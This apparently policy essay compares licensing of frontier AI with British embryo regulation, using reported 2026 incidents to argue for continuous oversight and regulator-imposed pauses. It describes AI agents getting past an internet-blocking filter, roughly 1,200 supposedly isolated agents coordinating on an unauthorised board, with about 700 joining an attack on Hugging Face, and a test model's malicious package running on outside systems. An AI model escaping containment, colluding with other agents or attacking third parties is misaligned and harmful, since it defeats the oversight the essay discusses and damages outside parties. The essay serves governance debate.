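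A developer could accept the Authority's target of four months for the first decision, because it plans and builds for a large run well in advance. Four months at each of the three later stages would leave the model idle for a year in total, so the regulator would have to make those decisions in days or weeks. British embryologists dispose of their embryos at the end of their work, whereas the committee would have to decide who may keep the model and on what terms.

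### What developers knew in the summer of 2026

Accounts of the 2026 incidents show when developers learned of dangers. Most come from the companies themselves, and outsiders have been able to check only some of them.

OpenAI knew enough to delay at least one training run before starting it. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, and that it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for release. It was less certain about GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level of cyber risk, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. It did not say that the model had reached that level until 1 September. OpenAI had the model available during those three and a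 half weeks, whereas a committee deciding before training would have had only a forecast.

OpenAI also caught one problem during training. On 20 September an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the wider pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both explanations may be right, but the public had no independent body to ask.

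In the worst incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a research group that tests AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The breaches that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July occurred in tests dating back to April.

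Testing before release did work in one later case. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding in internal tests that the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks.

The timing of these discoveries is a reason not to rely on a single licensing decision before training. A regulator that granted a licence at the start would have trusted containment that failed months later. The regulator would have needed continuous access to the developers' logs and the power to stop work when a problem appeared in them.

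The pauses also weaken the objection that a regulator could not realistically halt a frontier company. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both remained in business. But each company decided for itself when to stop, what to exempt and when it was safe to resume, whereas a laboratory whose licence the Authority has suspended cannot lift the suspension itself.

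### How far embryos and models differ

The most obvious difference is money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while the Authority runs on less than £7 million a year. Halpern reports that technology lobbyists spent more than €100 million in one year trying to make the EU's AI rules voluntary. Embryo regulation also faces commercial interests. The Department of Health and Social Care's 2023 review describes fertility treatment as "a commercial and often privately funded activity", and a wealthy clinic owner once defeated the Authority in court. The comparison still holds despite the difference in scale, but an AI regulator would need a levy that developers could not threaten to withhold, salaries high enough to attract good engineers, and some limits that it had no power to bargain away.

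Williams's objection about speed is more serious. Mitochondrial donation took eleven and a half years to get from a research licence to a treatment licence. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical cyber risk in about seven months. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* estimates that a new American agency could also take years to set up, and notes that the agency's rules on certifying models would normally have to go through public comment and a White House review.

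Much of the delay over mitochondrial donation, however, came from experiments and changes to the law, and the licensing decisions were much quicker. AI is developing too fast for a country to settle the moral questions at leisure before the technology arrives, as Hunt and Baroness Harding hope it can. But licensing could still work, provided that the legislature sets only a few outer limits and lets the regulator change technical thresholds quickly. An AI equivalent of the Voluntary Licensing Authority, with access to company logs, could also start work without waiting for an Act.

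Rivalry between states has no real parallel in embryology, because no government has feared losing a war if another country grew embryos to day 15. In the January debate, one peer said that the first to build superintelligence would probably take everything, and that a one-sided moratorium would restrain the West while North Korea or al-Qaeda carried on unseen. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, which is doubtful while frontier training needs so much electricity. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI listed in September 2026 could draw about 946 megawatts, close to the output of a nuclear reactor. His argument against a one-sided moratorium is stronger for a rival like China, which has data centres and able developers of its own.

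If one country banned the building of more capable models, the ban probably wouldn't last, because each foreign advance would add to the pressure for repeal. A licence that lets the work continue under conditions would face less of that pressure. A government that fears its rivals should want its own companies to guard their model weights and control their AI agents anyway. Harding suggests that countries trying to cooperate learn from ICANN, the non-governmental body that maintains the internet's core functions. Halpern observes, however, that such a body would lack a government's means of enforcement.

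British law can let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory because a mistake there harms no future person. AI has no equivalent stage, because the research itself can cause harm. The attack on Hugging Face came from a test, and a malicious software package that one of Anthropic's models made during testing ran on 15 outside systems. An AI licence would therefore have to cover testing and internal use, with containment rules more like those for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses.

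Finished models are also easy to copy. When the Authority revokes a research licence, it can have each remaining embryo accounted for, but revoking a developer's licence would not affect copies of the weights that someone had already stolen or published. Germany faced a milder version of this problem with imported stem cells, which it tried to control with a cut-off date.

Revoking permission cannot contain a model once its weights are public, because anyone can copy them. The law should therefore guard most closely against publishing the weights or keeping them where outsiders could steal them. No regulator can later reverse these steps, just as none can reverse placing an embryo in a woman. A legislature that wanted an absolute prohibition could ban both steps for models above a danger threshold, but it would need testers whose findings it was willing to trust.
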